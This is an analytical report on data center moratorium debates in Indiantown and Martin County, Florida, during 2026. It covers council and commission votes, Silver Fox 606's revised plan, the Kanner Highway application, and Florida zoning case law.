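The strongest argument for a pause was that the village could lift it at any time but could not easily undo a data center. One resident asked the council to slow down and study the "profound, irreversible risks." Carroll McAlister, a lifelong resident, feared that Indiantown would become an "industrial corridor" and lose what remained of its rural character. Another resident objected to the loss of agricultural land.

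Eric Miller, the retired technology entrepreneur who had been following the projects since spring, made a more practical case. He told WPTV that the village should pause until it knew its infrastructure could handle "12 million more square feet of roof," or about 275 acres. Silver Fox's first plan and the limit at Tesoro Groves total only about 4 million square feet, so Miller was either counting other projects or expecting the known ones to grow. His argument does not depend on the exact total, because even one 50-megawatt data center with evaporative cooling would use most of the village's spare water.

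Jean Wright, who complained of months of official denials, took Loeb's threat as further evidence that residents needed more information. Her point was fair, since a company doesn't usually send a lawyer to defend a project it has no plans to build.

### Residents who wanted to keep the option open

Supporters of data centers also said they wanted time to learn. One resident urged the council to reject the one-year pause because "keeping the door open does not approve data centers." On this view, the village could study each proposal as it arrived and turn down the bad ones, while a pause might drive away a good project before anyone had seen the details. Another speaker thought data centers could be a "game changer" for the village if it zoned them appropriately.

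This argument is persuasive for land that still needs a rezoning, because the council can study the project and then refuse to rezone. It is less persuasive for Silver Fox. If Loeb was right about the heavy industrial district, the council could not reject a plan that met the existing rules because it later learned something worrying about data centers. It would have to adopt stricter rules in time for them to apply to the application.

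The landowner Rory Greenberg offered the village a more concrete benefit, the cleanup of his contaminated property. The property was almost certainly the old steel mill, so the benefit would not come from Silver Fox's project.

If Greenberg could pay for the cleanup by building a data center, the village would get a cleaner site and a new taxpayer on land that can't be used for homes or farms. The village would also lose far less habitat than it would at Silver Fox or Tesoro Groves. He told the council that anyone who had sat through a village budget hearing understood the "bottom-line reality" of its finances. His quoted remarks included no estimate of the cleanup's cost or the taxes.

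Greenberg also said that closed-loop cooling had made data centers better neighbors. A useful commitment would have specified the whole cooling system and set a noise limit at the property line.

The members had heard opposite conclusions about SB 180 from Silver Fox's lawyers and from James Fishback, the former candidate for governor, and their own attorney was about to leave.

### The 4-1 vote to wait

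The council voted 4-1 not to go ahead with the moratorium that night. A majority wanted a legal opinion from an interim village attorney first, according to WQCS. WPTV reported that the wording of the resolution was the main problem and that members wanted "lawsuit-proof" language. One member, whom the station did not name, said the council needed to know what the law prohibited and what "authority remains available to this village."

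WPTV described this as a vote against pausing applications, while WQCS described it as a delay. Both are accurate, but WPTV's description could suggest that four members supported data centers. Only one member dissented, so at least two of the three newcomers must have voted with the majority. Breckenridge reported that the same council moved a moratorium ordinance forward in November.

Neither station named the dissenter or gave a reason for the vote. It seems likely that the member wanted an immediate pause, but they could also have opposed any moratorium and voted no to avoid leaving the question open. The official minutes should identify the member, though they may not record the reason.

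Vose recommended that the law firm Weiss Serota take over as interim counsel immediately after the meeting. His departure was a good reason to wait. If the council had passed the resolution, Silver Fox could have quoted the village's own attorney in its lawsuit, and a new attorney would have had to defend wording someone else drafted. A new attorney might also reach a different conclusion about SB 180, or at least write a narrower measure.

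But the delay left the village open to new applications for at least the two months before the ordinance moved forward, and Silver Fox's revised plan became public during that time. The council could have reduced the risk by telling staff to start on the notices and the planning board hearing while the new attorney studied the law, but neither station reported that it did.

Some residents nevertheless left feeling cautiously optimistic, WPTV reported. Miller, who wanted a pause, thought there was "common ground" for one.

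### The council replaces the village manager

At the same meeting, Dowling called on the council to fire village manager Taryn Kryzda. He argued that staff should follow the new council's vision and that Kryzda had "stated on record that she is in support." WQCS did not quote him saying what she supported, but he almost certainly meant data centers. The council voted 3-2 to fire her.

WPTV reported a different reason, that some members had no confidence in Kryzda. Both explanations could be true, since a member who believed she favored data centers might not trust her to carry out a moratorium. Her best-known remarks were more cautious than Dowling's description suggests. Her July warning about state funding was an argument against a legal fight, but not necessarily for data centers. She may have gone further on another occasion.

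Neither station reported how each member voted. The tally is consistent with a split between the three newcomers and the two members who had not been up for election, but it doesn't prove one. Dipaolo, Vose and Kryzda, who had all raised legal or financial objections to Onsager's pause in July, were no longer in village government after September 1.

The council appointed Mike Giardino as interim manager. Stuart's city commission had fired him the week before, according to WQCS's *Stuart commission fires city manager; Appoints new mayor in leadership shake up* (2026). Commissioner Campbell Rich said he meant no criticism of Giardino. He wanted to bring back Giardino's predecessor, who he thought could repair the city's relationship with state legislators, because Stuart had gone three years without an allocation from the state.

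This was an odd recommendation for Indiantown, which depends on state grants and was considering a measure that its former mayor feared would anger legislators. Stuart had hired Giardino only earlier that year, though, so most of its trouble getting state money came before he started.

Giardino told WPTV that "a few of the council members" had invited him to Indiantown after he lost his job, so at least some of them had thought about a replacement before they fired Kryzda. WPTV called the appointment a surprise. Residents had demanded more openness, but those WPTV interviewed were pleased. Miller said the members had acted "for the right reasons, not out of spite." Jackson Brown also welcomed the change but warned that Giardino would have to take instruction from the council, and the council from the people.

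Giardino is a Navy veteran who used to run commercial airports, which he compared to running a small city. He promised transparency and said he believed the council had heard its constituents. Breckenridge (2026) reported on September 14, in *Indiantown approves contract for interim village manager*, that the council had approved a contract for at least six months. He would therefore be in charge of the staff while the village prepared its moratorium ordinance.

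## Martin County's one-year moratorium, August to October 2026

The Martin County commission began work on its own data center moratorium on August 25, a week before Indiantown's council decided to wait, and adopted it nine weeks later. County attorney Elysse Elder had told the commissioners that state law might allow a moratorium, while Indiantown's attorney had advised against one. The ordinance applies only to unincorporated land, so it did not affect Silver Fox or Tesoro Groves.

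### The vote on August 25

The commissioners had no vote on data centers scheduled that day. They acted after hearing from residents, according to WJNO's *Martin Is Latest Florida County To Consider Moratorium On Data Centers* (2026).

The residents wanted a temporary halt. WPTV reported that they worried about noise, air quality, water and the electrical system. One speaker pointed out that a hyperscale data center also brings substations, transmission lines, generators and new roads. James Fishback, the former candidate for governor who spoke in Indiantown a week later, asked why the county would want a data center at all.

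According to WQCS, developers had already proposed several data centers in the area and withdrawn them after local opposition. A moratorium could still matter because a developer who withdraws can come back, as Silver Fox 606 did by September.

Commissioner Edward Ciampi moved to have staff return with a proposal for a one-year moratorium. He wanted to hear from experts during that year, but said "we have to push the pause button first." Commissioner Eileen Vargas said the one-year length was not "hard and fast" because the subject kept changing. The motion passed 4-1.

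Stacey Hetherington cast the vote against it. She was concerned about the county's legal position, which Elder had just called a gray area. She said she would prefer a presentation to a motion directing the county toward a moratorium.

WPTV reported that the commission voted to discuss a possible moratorium at its next meeting. WQCS reported that the commission told staff to bring back a proposal. WQCS's account fits the quoted remarks better, because Hetherington's objection would make little sense if the motion had only scheduled a discussion.

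Her approach would have let the commissioners hear about the legal risk before staff drafted anything, but it would probably have delayed the ordinance by at least one meeting. Ciampi's approach carried little risk at that stage, because if someone objected under SB 180, the county could still withdraw the proposal in time to avoid legal fees. The commission could also have scheduled the presentation while staff were drafting.

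Ciampi was right about the need to act quickly. A developer submitted plans for a project of nearly 1 million square feet just before the moratorium took effect, according to *Martin County commissioners explore options to stop proposed data center* (Breckenridge, 2026).

### Were 38 counties considering a moratorium?

Ciampi supported his motion with what he called "simple math," saying that 38 Florida counties either had a moratorium or were considering one. That would be 57 percent of the state's 67. He did not name the 38 counties in his reported remarks.

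At least six Florida counties had adopted data center moratoriums by then. Hernando County voted 4-0 on June 23 for a 365-day moratorium on large-scale data centers (Safuto, *Hernando commission approves 365-day data center moratorium*, 2026). Pasco County followed with a unanimous vote in July (Tampa Bay Beacons, *Pasco unanimously passes moratorium on data centers*, 2026). DeSoto and Sarasota counties also adopted moratoriums in July, Sarasota by a 5-0 vote (Business Observer, *Sarasota County bans data center applications for one year*). Flagler County approved a one-year moratorium on August 3 (Palm Coast Observer, *Flagler County approves one-year data center moratorium*, 2026). Nassau County paired its moratorium with a fact-finding committee that Joshua Florence, a commission candidate, wanted Putnam County to copy.

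Another seven local governments had started work on a moratorium. Palm Beach County had already frozen applications. Citrus County commissioners told staff to draft a moratorium, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Citrus County moves toward data center pause as concerns grow*, and Hillsborough County (2026) recorded a similar order on August 5. 352today reported that Clay and Madison counties had ordinance texts and that Marion County was preparing one. Bay County's commission told staff to study possible rules, including a temporary moratorium, according to LCP News' *County Commission Takes Vote on Resolution Concerning Data Centers*.

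Four more counties were considering a moratorium only in a loose sense. Charlotte County held a workshop on data centers in June (Charlotte County, 2026). Pinellas County officials were waiting for legal opinions, and Putnam County had received Florence's request. Rick's Blog reported that Escambia County Commissioner Lumon May asked about putting a ban on the agenda, and that the county attorney explained that even a moratorium would need an ordinance and a public hearing.

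That makes 17 counties, or 18 with Martin, though some of the discussions may have taken place after Ciampi spoke. The true number is probably higher, because a workshop in a small rural county can easily go unreported. Ciampi's figure is therefore possible, but only if it includes many counties that had done little more than talk. Far fewer had adopted a moratorium, and those counties are the better precedent for a commissioner worried about a lawsuit.

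### The Hobe Sound rezoning

In September, the commissioners considered a rezoning request in Hobe Sound, an unincorporated community near the coast in southeastern Martin County. Residents opposed the initial request because it would have allowed heavier industrial uses, which some feared could include a data center. The commission reached a compromise, according to *Martin County rezoning vote draws data center concerns in Hobe Sound* (Breckenridge, 2026). The compromise presumably limited the heavier uses that residents opposed.

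The residents had good reason to care about zoning even with a moratorium on the way, because the new zoning would outlast it. If the zoning allowed data centers, the owner could wait a year and apply.

Citrus County had a similar dispute when Deltona Corporation, a real estate company, wanted to rezone nearly 800 acres at an industrial park. Tampa Bay 28 reported that the new zoning could have allowed data centers, although nobody had publicly announced one for the site.

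The county also had a stronger legal position in Hobe Sound than it did with the moratorium. When an owner asks for more permissive zoning, the commission can refuse or negotiate without making any existing rule stricter, so SB 180 is much less of an obstacle. But the commission has this option only when the owner needs new zoning.

### Adoption on October 27

The moratorium ordinance needed two public hearings. Florida law normally requires at least ten days between them for an ordinance that changes what owners may do with their land, so the first hearing should have taken place by October 17.

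At the second reading, residents spoke against a data center proposed along western Kanner Highway, which some considered too close to homes and schools. Others wanted more study of how data centers affect nearby communities, WJNO reported. The commissioners then adopted the moratorium 4-0.

All five commissioners had voted in August, but only four voted in October, all in favor. Hetherington either supported the moratorium in the end or was the one who didn't vote, and the minutes would show which.

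If she changed her mind, she would not have been alone, since opposition faded in Palm Beach County. Commissioners there split 5-2 over their freeze on applications in July, but voted 7-0 for a moratorium at first reading on August 27 and adopted it unanimously on September 24 (Dorsainvil, 2026, *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium on new hyperscale AI*).

### Which data centers a moratorium covers

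WJNO described Martin County's ordinance as a ban on "large-scale AI data centers." Sutton called it a moratorium on data centers, without mentioning size. The difference could matter in court, because SB 484, the law Elder relied on, gives the county little support for stopping data centers below 50 megawatts.

Palm Beach County wrote its definition of "Large-Scale Data Center" to match state law. In a staff report, county staff proposed adding the category to the land development code as a separate use, then placing a moratorium on that use (Palm Beach County, 2026). The definition covers any facility with an expected peak demand of 50 megawatts or more, according to WLRN's *Palm Beach County commissioners put a halt on massive artificial intelligence* (2026).

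The county measures demand across the whole site, so two 30-megawatt buildings on separate parcels of the same property would count as a 60-megawatt data center. Without that rule, each building would fall below the threshold, and the developer could avoid the moratorium by splitting the project.

A moratorium without a threshold needs no such rule, but it also stops small projects that few residents would notice. One speaker told Pasco's commissioners that about 100 data centers already operate in Florida, most of which must be far smaller than the campuses that residents fear. *Data center moratorium stays on track* (Cotey, 2026) reports that David Miltenberger, who runs Stellaris Data Centers, asked Pasco for an exception because his project was smaller and, he said, would use none of the county's water. During the debate over Marion County's draft, a commissioner also called it a mistake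 to treat all data centers as equal in size and impact, 352today reported.

### Applications already filed

The governments differed most in how they treated developers who applied early.

| Government | When new applications stop | Applications already filed |
|---|---|---|
| Martin County | By October 27, 2026 | One earlier application stays under review |
| Palm Beach County | July 2026, through zoning in progress | The July freeze covered new applications |
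| DeSoto County | July 28, 2026 | Rezonings for one project of more than 800 acres continue |
| North Port (draft at first reading) | On final adoption | Staff continue their review, but final approval waits |
| Madison County (draft) | On final adoption | Stop as well |
| Hillsborough County (draft ordered) | After October 1, 2027, or when the state law expires | Developers can keep applying until then |

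Palm Beach County handled the timing best. It declared zoning in progress in July, which stopped new applications more than two months before it adopted the moratorium. Martin County's commissioners discussed a moratorium publicly for nine weeks, and a developer submitted an application before they finished. They could have tried the same freeze in August, although Elder's legal argument would have been weaker for a measure that was not yet an ordinance.

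DeSoto County exempted one project from its moratorium. The county had supported the project and tried to speed it up through a special economic program, Suncoast Searchlight reported. Four commissioners voted for the moratorium and the fifth recused himself. The exemption reduced the risk of a lawsuit from the developer with the most money at stake, but it meant the moratorium had little effect on the project that had caused months of opposition.

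Madison County's draft went furthest in the other direction, as it would stop the county from accepting, reviewing or approving any data center application, including those filed before the ordinance took effect, according to the text posted online by WWALS (2026), a river conservation group. The draft also gives property owners notice that the permanent rules might be looser or stricter than the existing ones, or might prohibit data centers outright. Leaving the outcome open could help the county argue that it hasn't yet proposed a stricter rule, although the moratorium itself would be one.

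Hillsborough County chose the legally safest option. Its moratorium would begin only after SB 180's freeze on stricter local rules had ended, so the freeze could not block it. However, anyone can apply during the almost 14 months between the August order and the start of the moratorium.

### Whether a year is long enough

Most of the counties chose one year. According to Tampa Bay Beacons, Pasco County's attorney, Jeffrey Steinsnyder, advised that a moratorium can legally last only one year, though commissioners can extend it. North Port's draft ran for 18 months, so lawyers there evidently saw no such limit. Vargas's remark in August suggests that Martin County might also want an extension. A developer could challenge the extension even if nobody had challenged the original moratorium.

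A moratorium can also end early. Clay County's ordinance, which Putnam County (2026) included in its records, lasts 12 months or until new data center rules take effect. It requires staff to study subjects such as wetlands, noise, lighting and rules elsewhere in the country, then recommend zoning, permitting and infrastructure standards. Martin County's pause may also be able to end early, since WJNO reported that it lasts "up to" one year.

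Marion County's staff estimated that rewriting the development code or comprehensive plan would take at least six months, not counting further study. By that estimate, a year is enough if Martin County's staff begin promptly. But the state's independent study of data centers is due less than four months before the moratorium expires. If the county wants to use the study, staff would have to write most of the rules before seeing it, or the commission would have to extend the moratorium.

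Martin County benefited from acting late because its moratorium will last almost four weeks beyond the end of SB 180's freeze on October 1, 2027. The one-year moratoriums that other counties adopted in June, July and August 2026 are due to expire before the freeze ends. Palm Beach County's should expire about a week before it does. Those counties must either extend their moratoriums or rely on SB 484 to adopt stricter rules.

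Because the freeze covers even proposals, a cautious county would have only four weeks, in October 2027, to advertise its rules, hold a planning hearing and complete two readings.

Carl Zalak III, who chaired Marion County's commission, argued that a moratorium alone was insufficient because a developer might overturn it in court and then apply for a special use permit. "We have nothing to grade that special use permit on," he said. He wanted a workshop to develop standards as a backup. The same concern applies to Martin County, since a successful lawsuit would leave it with whatever rules it had before October. But if the new standards were stricter than the old ones, the developer could use SB 180 to challenge them too.

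### The case against a pause

The economic objection to a moratorium is that investors will go elsewhere. Pellegrino, a critic of Citrus County's moratorium, argued that the county would lose jobs and growth that "neighboring communities are actively working to attract," according to Floridian Press' *Citrus County Issues Moratorium on Data Centers to Consider Pros & Cons*.

This argument is weaker when neighboring counties also have moratoriums. A developer who left Martin County for Palm Beach County, just to the south, would have found a moratorium there too, but could still go to a county without one or to another state. The number of counties Ciampi cited helps his side here, because a county loses less investment by pausing if most others do the same.

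The county would lose all of the project's tax revenue if the developer left, but would receive it a year later if the moratorium only delayed construction by a year. A project that still needs a power study from FPL might lose little time, since the developer could order the study during the moratorium.

Developers could also turn to Indiantown, which had no moratorium in October. The county would still collect property tax on a data center there, but the village council would decide where it was built and how much water it could take from the village system. For western Martin County residents just outside the village, this could be worse than having no county moratorium, because they can't vote for the council.

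Landowners disagree about whether a pause helps them. In Pasco County, a woman whose family owns a 100-acre farm told commissioners that someone had "aggressively" approached her about selling it for a data center. She wanted a three-to-five-year moratorium to keep buyers away. The owner of a dead citrus grove in Martin County might welcome such an offer. At the price per acre Silver Fox 606 paid, 100 acres would bring about $2.9 million, but that land was already zoned industrial, and a farm would probably sell for less.

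Martin County could have avoided these drawbacks by relying on its existing rules, but those rules may offer less protection than they appear to. In Charlotte County, the planning official thought existing policies might not allow a data center at all. He and the county attorney warned that a developer could appeal that interpretation to the zoning board and then to court. The commissioners worried that they would lose control of the decision if they left the rules unchanged.

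## Silver Fox's new plan and Indiantown's moratorium ordinance, September to November 2026

While Martin County worked on its ordinance, Silver Fox 606 presented a new plan for its land in Indiantown, and the village council again considered a moratorium. The council advanced an ordinance in early November and scheduled the deciding vote for November 19. No news outlet appears to have reported the result.

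### The open house on September 21

Adam Kramer, an executive of Project Silver Fox, hosted an open house for residents on September 21. The company's lawyer, Ethan Loeb, had offered one three weeks earlier as the alternative to a lawsuit. WIOD reported that Kramer called the project "an economic opportunity for the community" that would create jobs and tax revenue. He said that new cooling technology would make it a "waterless" facility that would not use Indiantown's water, and that the building would be smaller than in the first plan.

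It is unclear whether the data center's intended user sent anyone, as Loeb had said it would be willing to do.

| | First plan, withdrawn in April | Revised plan, September |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | About 2 million square feet | Smaller, exact figure unknown |
| Land developed | 296 of 606 acres | Less of the 606 acres, exact figure unknown |
| Cooling | Two lakes, reportedly for cooling | "Waterless" |
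| Electrical equipment | Two feeders, four transformers, four transmission feeds | Unknown |
| Permanent jobs | About 300 | Promised, number unknown |
| Application | Master site plan, withdrawn | Filing date unknown |

The new plan responds most directly to the fear that a data center would drain the village's water supply. But the company could keep a promise not to use the village's water and still cool the building by evaporating water from its own well. Even with dry cooling, 300 employees would use 4,500 gallons a day, assuming 15 gallons each. That is less than 1 percent of the extra water the village could have pumped under its permit in 2024. The village would therefore lose little by letting the building connect to its system, and would gain more from a site plan condition prohibiting evaporative cooling.

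A smaller building does not necessarily use less electricity. If the first plan had averaged 150 watts per square foot, its 2 million square feet would have drawn 300 megawatts. A building with a quarter less floor area would draw the same amount at 200 watts per square foot, and developers can reach higher densities by packing AI chips more tightly. Residents would need the company to disclose the load in megawatts to know whether the project's electricity demand had fallen.

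At the first plan's ratio of workers to floor area, each 100,000 square feet the company removed would mean 15 fewer jobs. Tax revenue might fall by a much smaller percentage, because servers make up most of an AI data center's value and a smaller building can hold just as many servers.

Dropping the lakes could explain part of the reduction in land, although large developments in Florida usually need ponds for stormwater. Using less land would make it easier to avoid the site's 230 acres of wetlands. Residents would need a map of the new layout to tell whether it avoids the wetlands.

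### Heat, noise and a "land grab"

Many residents came to object. According to WIOD, one called the project "a money grab, a land grab," and others feared the heat and noise. Solache reported that the changes had not eased many residents' concerns.

Worries about heat and noise are harder for Kramer to answer than worries about water, because his likely solution to the water problem, dry cooling, blows out hot air and usually needs more fans.

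The extra noise may be manageable on a property this large. Doubling the number of identical fans adds about 3 decibels, which a neighbor could offset by being about 40 percent farther away. If the 606 acres were roughly square, each side would be just under a mile long. The company could offset a good deal of the noise by putting the fans near the middle, and a smaller building would leave more room to do so. Building close to a property line could make the noise worse.

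The "land grab" complaint is less precise, because Silver Fox 606 already owned the land, which was zoned for industry. The resident may have meant that outside investors would profit from land that the community would lose. Substantial tax revenue from the project would partly address that concern, but no one can weigh the revenue Kramer promised against the loss without a figure.

### Whether Silver Fox filed an application

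WIOD's headline called the proposal "re-submitted," which suggests a formal application. Solache wrote only that the plan was "back before the public," which could describe just an open house. Developers often show a plan to neighbors before they file it.

Earlier evidence is also mixed on whether Silver Fox had filed again. In late August, four months after the company withdrew its first application, WQCS called Silver Fox 606 "one of the applicants." That could mean it had already filed a new application, or the reporter may have used the word loosely. On September 1, Loeb based his argument against a moratorium on the zoning. In the remarks WQCS quoted, he did not mention a pending application, although one would have strengthened his case.

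Silver Fox 606 had a strong reason to file that fall, since a moratorium might not cover an application it had already submitted. It had 59 days between the open house and the scheduled final vote. It seems more likely than not that the company filed something by November 19. The village's permit records should show whether and when it submitted a new master site plan, and whether staff found the plan complete.

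### The interim attorney's advice

It is unclear what the interim attorney advised after the September 1 meeting or whether the council hired Weiss Serota, the firm that departing attorney Wade Vose had recommended.

The firm would have known SB 180 well because it represents the local governments that sued to overturn the law's freeze on stricter development rules. That work could also have been awkward for Indiantown, because governments challenging the freeze have reason to emphasize how much it forbids, while a village defending a moratorium needs a court to read it narrowly. A lawyer can argue that a law is invalid and, if it is valid, that it doesn't apply, but Silver Fox's lawyers could still quote the firm's earlier description of the freeze in their brief.

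The costs would also differ. Staff at one Florida village said joining the lawsuit over SB 180 would initially cost $10,000, plus $5,000 for an appeal and another $5,000 if the case reached the state Supreme Court. Indiantown would have no other governments to share the cost of defending its own moratorium, and it could owe Silver Fox's legal fees if it lost.

Vose argued that an administrative pause would violate SB 180 whether it lasted 90 days or 12 months. The council later scheduled two readings of an ordinance, so it followed at least part of his August advice on procedure.

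The decision to schedule them suggests that the new attorney was more optimistic about the law. Garcia reported that members had asked for "lawsuit-proof" language, and they probably would not have gone ahead if told that any moratorium was plainly illegal. But the attorney may only have told them that the question was uncertain and that a careful ordinance would reduce the risk, which would be close to what Elysse Elder, the county's attorney, told the commissioners in August.

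The ordinance's wording would be better evidence of the attorney's legal reasoning than the council's decision to consider it. A 50-megawatt threshold would suggest that the attorney relied on SB 484, the 2026 law on large data centers. An exemption for property damaged by the 2024 hurricanes would probably mean that the attorney was using the narrower wording of SB 180's clause on moratoriums. An ordinance with neither provision would be easier to challenge.

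### Two readings in two weeks

Breckenridge reported that by October 26 the council had scheduled the first reading for a special meeting on November 5 and the second for November 19. That schedule put the final vote 79 days after the council decided to wait, while the county had taken 63 days from its first vote to adoption.

The two-week gap between readings satisfied the state's usual ten-day minimum and gave residents one last chance to ask for changes. But if the council made a major change at the second reading, it might have to advertise the ordinance again and hold another hearing.

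The planning board should have held its hearing by November 5, but it is unclear whether it did. The board might have been skeptical of a moratorium if the majority that supported the Tesoro Groves zoning in April was still in place. The board's recommendation would not have bound the council, but a skipped hearing would have given Silver Fox a simple procedural argument that did not depend on how a judge read SB 180.

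The council moved the moratorium forward at the start of November and planned to vote on it again on November 19, according to Breckenridge. The vote count at first reading is unknown. The ordinance needed three votes to pass, so the three members elected in August could have adopted it by themselves if they agreed.

### What the ordinance might cover

The length, size threshold and exemptions in the village's ordinance are also unknown. The September measure would have lasted a year, but the council could have chosen a different period in November. A one-year moratorium from November 19, 2026, would end seven weeks after SB 180's freeze expires, while Martin County's would end less than four weeks after. The village could fit a planning board hearing and two readings into seven weeks if staff had the new rules ready, but it would have little time to correct a mistake.

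Silver Fox's project would almost certainly reach a 50-megawatt threshold. The first plan called for 2 million square feet, and 50 megawatts over that area is only 25 watts per square foot, much less than an AI data center normally needs. Even a building half that size would reach the threshold at 50 watts per square foot. To stay below it, the company would need a far smaller project than the one Kramer seems to have described.

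The council could also have limited the moratorium to the heavy industrial district. If Loeb was right about that district, this would have stopped the projects most able to proceed without a rezoning. But it would also have seemed aimed at Silver Fox, which could have helped the company in court, and it would have left out Tesoro Groves, where the zoning agreement with FPL also makes a data center possible.

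FPL had less to lose from a villagewide moratorium than Silver Fox 606. The utility described its zoning as "a planning framework for future development, not a specific project or site plan," according to WPTV. With no building to propose, it could wait a year at little cost, unless a customer was unwilling to wait. Silver Fox had borrowed $12 million against its land by the end of June 2025, so a year's delay could cost it about $960,000 in interest at an assumed rate of 8 percent.

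### The data center committee

The council also planned a November 19 vote on a new data center committee, Breckenridge reported. Its members and exact task are unknown. The plan resembles Nassau County's decision to combine a moratorium with a fact-finding committee. The new committee could provide the outside expertise that Karen Onsager and Janet Hernandez requested in July and August.

A committee could be useful even if a court struck down the moratorium. Studying water capacity or noise does not make any rule stricter, so SB 180 should not prevent it. The legal risk would increase if the committee started drafting stricter rules for the council before October 2027, because SB 180's freeze also covers proposals.

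The committee's assignment would affect whether its meetings had to be open to the public. Florida's open meetings law generally covers advisory groups that make recommendations, but not those that only gather facts. Residents had complained about secrecy for months, so the council would do well to open the meetings even if the law did not require it, and to offer Spanish interpretation.

A committee of landowners and business leaders would have trouble persuading the project's opponents, and Silver Fox could easily criticize one made up only of opponents. The village could also include a water engineer and an electrical engineer from outside Martin County, who would be better placed to question Kramer's claims about cooling.

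### The vote on November 19

It is unknown whether the council approved, rejected or postponed the moratorium on November 19, or what it decided about the committee. If the council rejected or postponed the moratorium, the rules under which Loeb says his client may build would still apply.

There is also no sign that Silver Fox 606 had sued by early December. The lack of a lawsuit is only weak evidence that the council rejected the ordinance, because a company that wants to recover its legal fees under SB 180 has a reason to send written notice and wait before suing. If the council adopted the ordinance on November 19 and Silver Fox sent its notice that day, the village would have had until December 17 to finish repealing it and avoid the fees.

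## Applications filed before the moratoriums, October to December 2026

Martin County's one-year moratorium doesn't stop a data center proposed along western Kanner Highway, because the developer applied before the ordinance took effect. By early December the commissioners were looking for other ways to block the project. Palm Beach County had faced a similar problem in July. Its own freeze on applications came too late to block a proposal called Project Tango.

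### The Kanner Highway proposal

The county is handling the application, so the site must be on unincorporated land and not at Tesoro Groves. It is unclear who the applicant is, how the land is zoned, exactly how far the site is from the nearest homes and school, and what the plans are for power and water.

Reports of the Kanner Highway data center's size conflict. On November 20, *We need answers* (Hussey, 2026) described a 1.6-million-square-foot data center near an elementary school. Twelve days later, Breckenridge gave the size as nearly 1 million square feet. The larger figure may cover the whole development and the smaller one only the data center. Commercial Observer confused the two when it called Project Tango a 3.7-million-square-foot data center, although warehouses made up more than half of that space. The Kanner Highway developer could also have reduced the plan between the two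 reports. The site plan would show which explanation is right.

Either version would probably be a hyperscale data center. At an assumed 150 watts per square foot, the smaller version, at 1 million square feet, would draw 150 megawatts, and the larger, at 1.6 million, would draw 240. If evaporation did all the cooling, the smaller version would lose about 1.4 million gallons of water a day and the larger about 2.3 million. Martin County Utilities has roughly 1.9 million gallons a day to spare, so the larger version would need another source or a different cooling method.

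### When the developer applied

WJNO reported that the developer submitted its request before "an earlier initial vote," most likely the ordinance's first reading. In October, Breckenridge reported only that the project met the county's requirements and was submitted before the second reading on October 27. The two accounts are compatible and WJNO's is more specific, so the developer probably applied before the first reading, which should have taken place by October 17.

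The "initial vote" could also mean August 25, when the commissioners told staff to prepare a moratorium. That seems less likely, because Breckenridge later wrote that the application arrived just before the moratorium took effect. The county's date stamp would settle the question. The date could matter in court because a developer who applied in early October had weeks of public warning, whereas before August 25 there was no county moratorium to anticipate.

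### The protest and the commissioners' options

In November, residents demanded answers about the project's effects on health and the environment and asked whether they would have any say in its approval, Hussey reported. County officials responded publicly, but it is unclear what they promised.

Residents' influence depends largely on whether the developer needs a rezoning, which would require public hearings and a vote. Under Martin County's *Development Review Procedures*, a rezoning request is a development application, and a written denial is a development order. A denial would therefore be a formal decision that the developer could challenge.

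Around December 1, the commissioners explored ways to stop the project. It is unclear which options they discussed or what county attorney Elysse Elder advised. Under Florida law, they could try to apply the moratorium anyway, deny the application after a hearing, or approve it with conditions. They could also ask the developer to withdraw or wait.

County commissioners can't refuse to consider a data center application. When Marion County residents asked why their commissioners could not ban such applications, county attorney Matthew Minter explained that anyone may petition the government for a permit "as long as it's a legal request," 352today reported.

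### When a pending ordinance reaches an earlier application

Florida courts sometimes let a government apply a rule to an application filed before the rule was adopted. The leading case on this *pending-ordinance rule* is *Smith v. City of Clearwater*, which the Second District Court of Appeal decided in 1980. The court held that a city could refuse a building permit if a zoning change that would prohibit the project was already pending when the owner applied. For a change to be pending, the responsible staff had to be actively working on it and the city commission had to know, but the change did not have to be before the commission yet.

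Local governments usually make this status public through zoning in progress. Madison County's draft, which WWALS posted, includes a notice to property owners that would also help the county invoke the rule.

Martin County had a plausible argument under *Smith* that its moratorium ordinance was pending from August 25, because the commissioners had ordered it themselves. That argument would apply if the developer filed in September or October.

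But the county has treated the project as exempt, and reversing that position would be difficult. If the ordinance protects applications filed before a certain date, a court would enforce that date. The commissioners could amend the ordinance, but the developer could argue that no measure covering its project was pending when it applied. And if SB 180 makes the ordinance void, the county gains nothing from having worked on it earlier.

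*Gardens Country Club v. Palm Beach County* (1991), a case from Martin County's appellate district, also helps the developer. The Fourth District held that Palm Beach County had to judge a developer's application by the comprehensive plan in effect when the developer filed it. The case concerned a new comprehensive plan, not a moratorium, so it doesn't directly overrule the reasoning in *Smith*.

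### When an owner has vested rights

An owner with a *vested right* can finish a project under the old rules even after the government changes them. The Florida Supreme Court stated the usual test in *City of Hollywood v. Hollywood Beach Hotel Co.* (1976). The owner must have relied in good faith on something the government did or failed to do, and must have changed its position or spent so much that taking the right away would be highly unfair.

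A building permit followed by construction is the clearest example. An application alone is much weaker because the government has not yet promised anything. Money spent on engineers and lawyers to prepare the application may not help much either, since every applicant has these expenses.

Buying land usually isn't enough to protect the buyer from a zoning change. In *Pasco County v. Tampa Development Corp.* (1978), the Second District held that a purchase alone does not give the buyer a right to rely on the land's existing zoning. Buyers have a stronger case when officials encouraged them. In *Town of Largo v. Imperial Homes Corp.* (1975), a developer bought land after the town zoned it as the developer wanted, and the same court prevented the town from taking that zoning back.

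The Kanner Highway developer probably has no vested right to build yet, because the county doesn't appear to have approved anything. The developer has a stronger claim to have its application reviewed. If county staff said that the application qualified for consideration under the old rules, and the developer then paid for further studies, the county would have trouble reversing that position. That reliance would protect the developer's right to a decision but wouldn't guarantee approval.

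### Why the commissioners can't decide by popularity

Commissioners act as legislators when they write a rule for the whole county, and can follow public opinion, but they usually act more like judges when they decide one owner's application. The Florida Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Board of County Commissioners of Brevard County v. Snyder* (1993), after a couple lost a request to rezone a half-acre lot that their neighbors opposed.

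Under *Snyder*, the owner must first show that the proposal is consistent with the comprehensive plan and meets the procedural requirements. The government must then show that keeping the existing zoning serves a legitimate public purpose. Its decision needs *competent substantial evidence*, meaning relevant facts that a reasonable person would accept as support. A court checks the hearing record for such evidence and does not reconsider the merits of the project.

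Widespread opposition alone doesn't meet this standard. In *City of Apopka v. Orange County* (1974), the Fourth District overturned the denial of an airport because the county had relied on residents' general objections. But residents can provide useful evidence if they testify about facts. The Third District accepted such testimony in a zoning case, *Metropolitan Dade County v. Blumenthal*.

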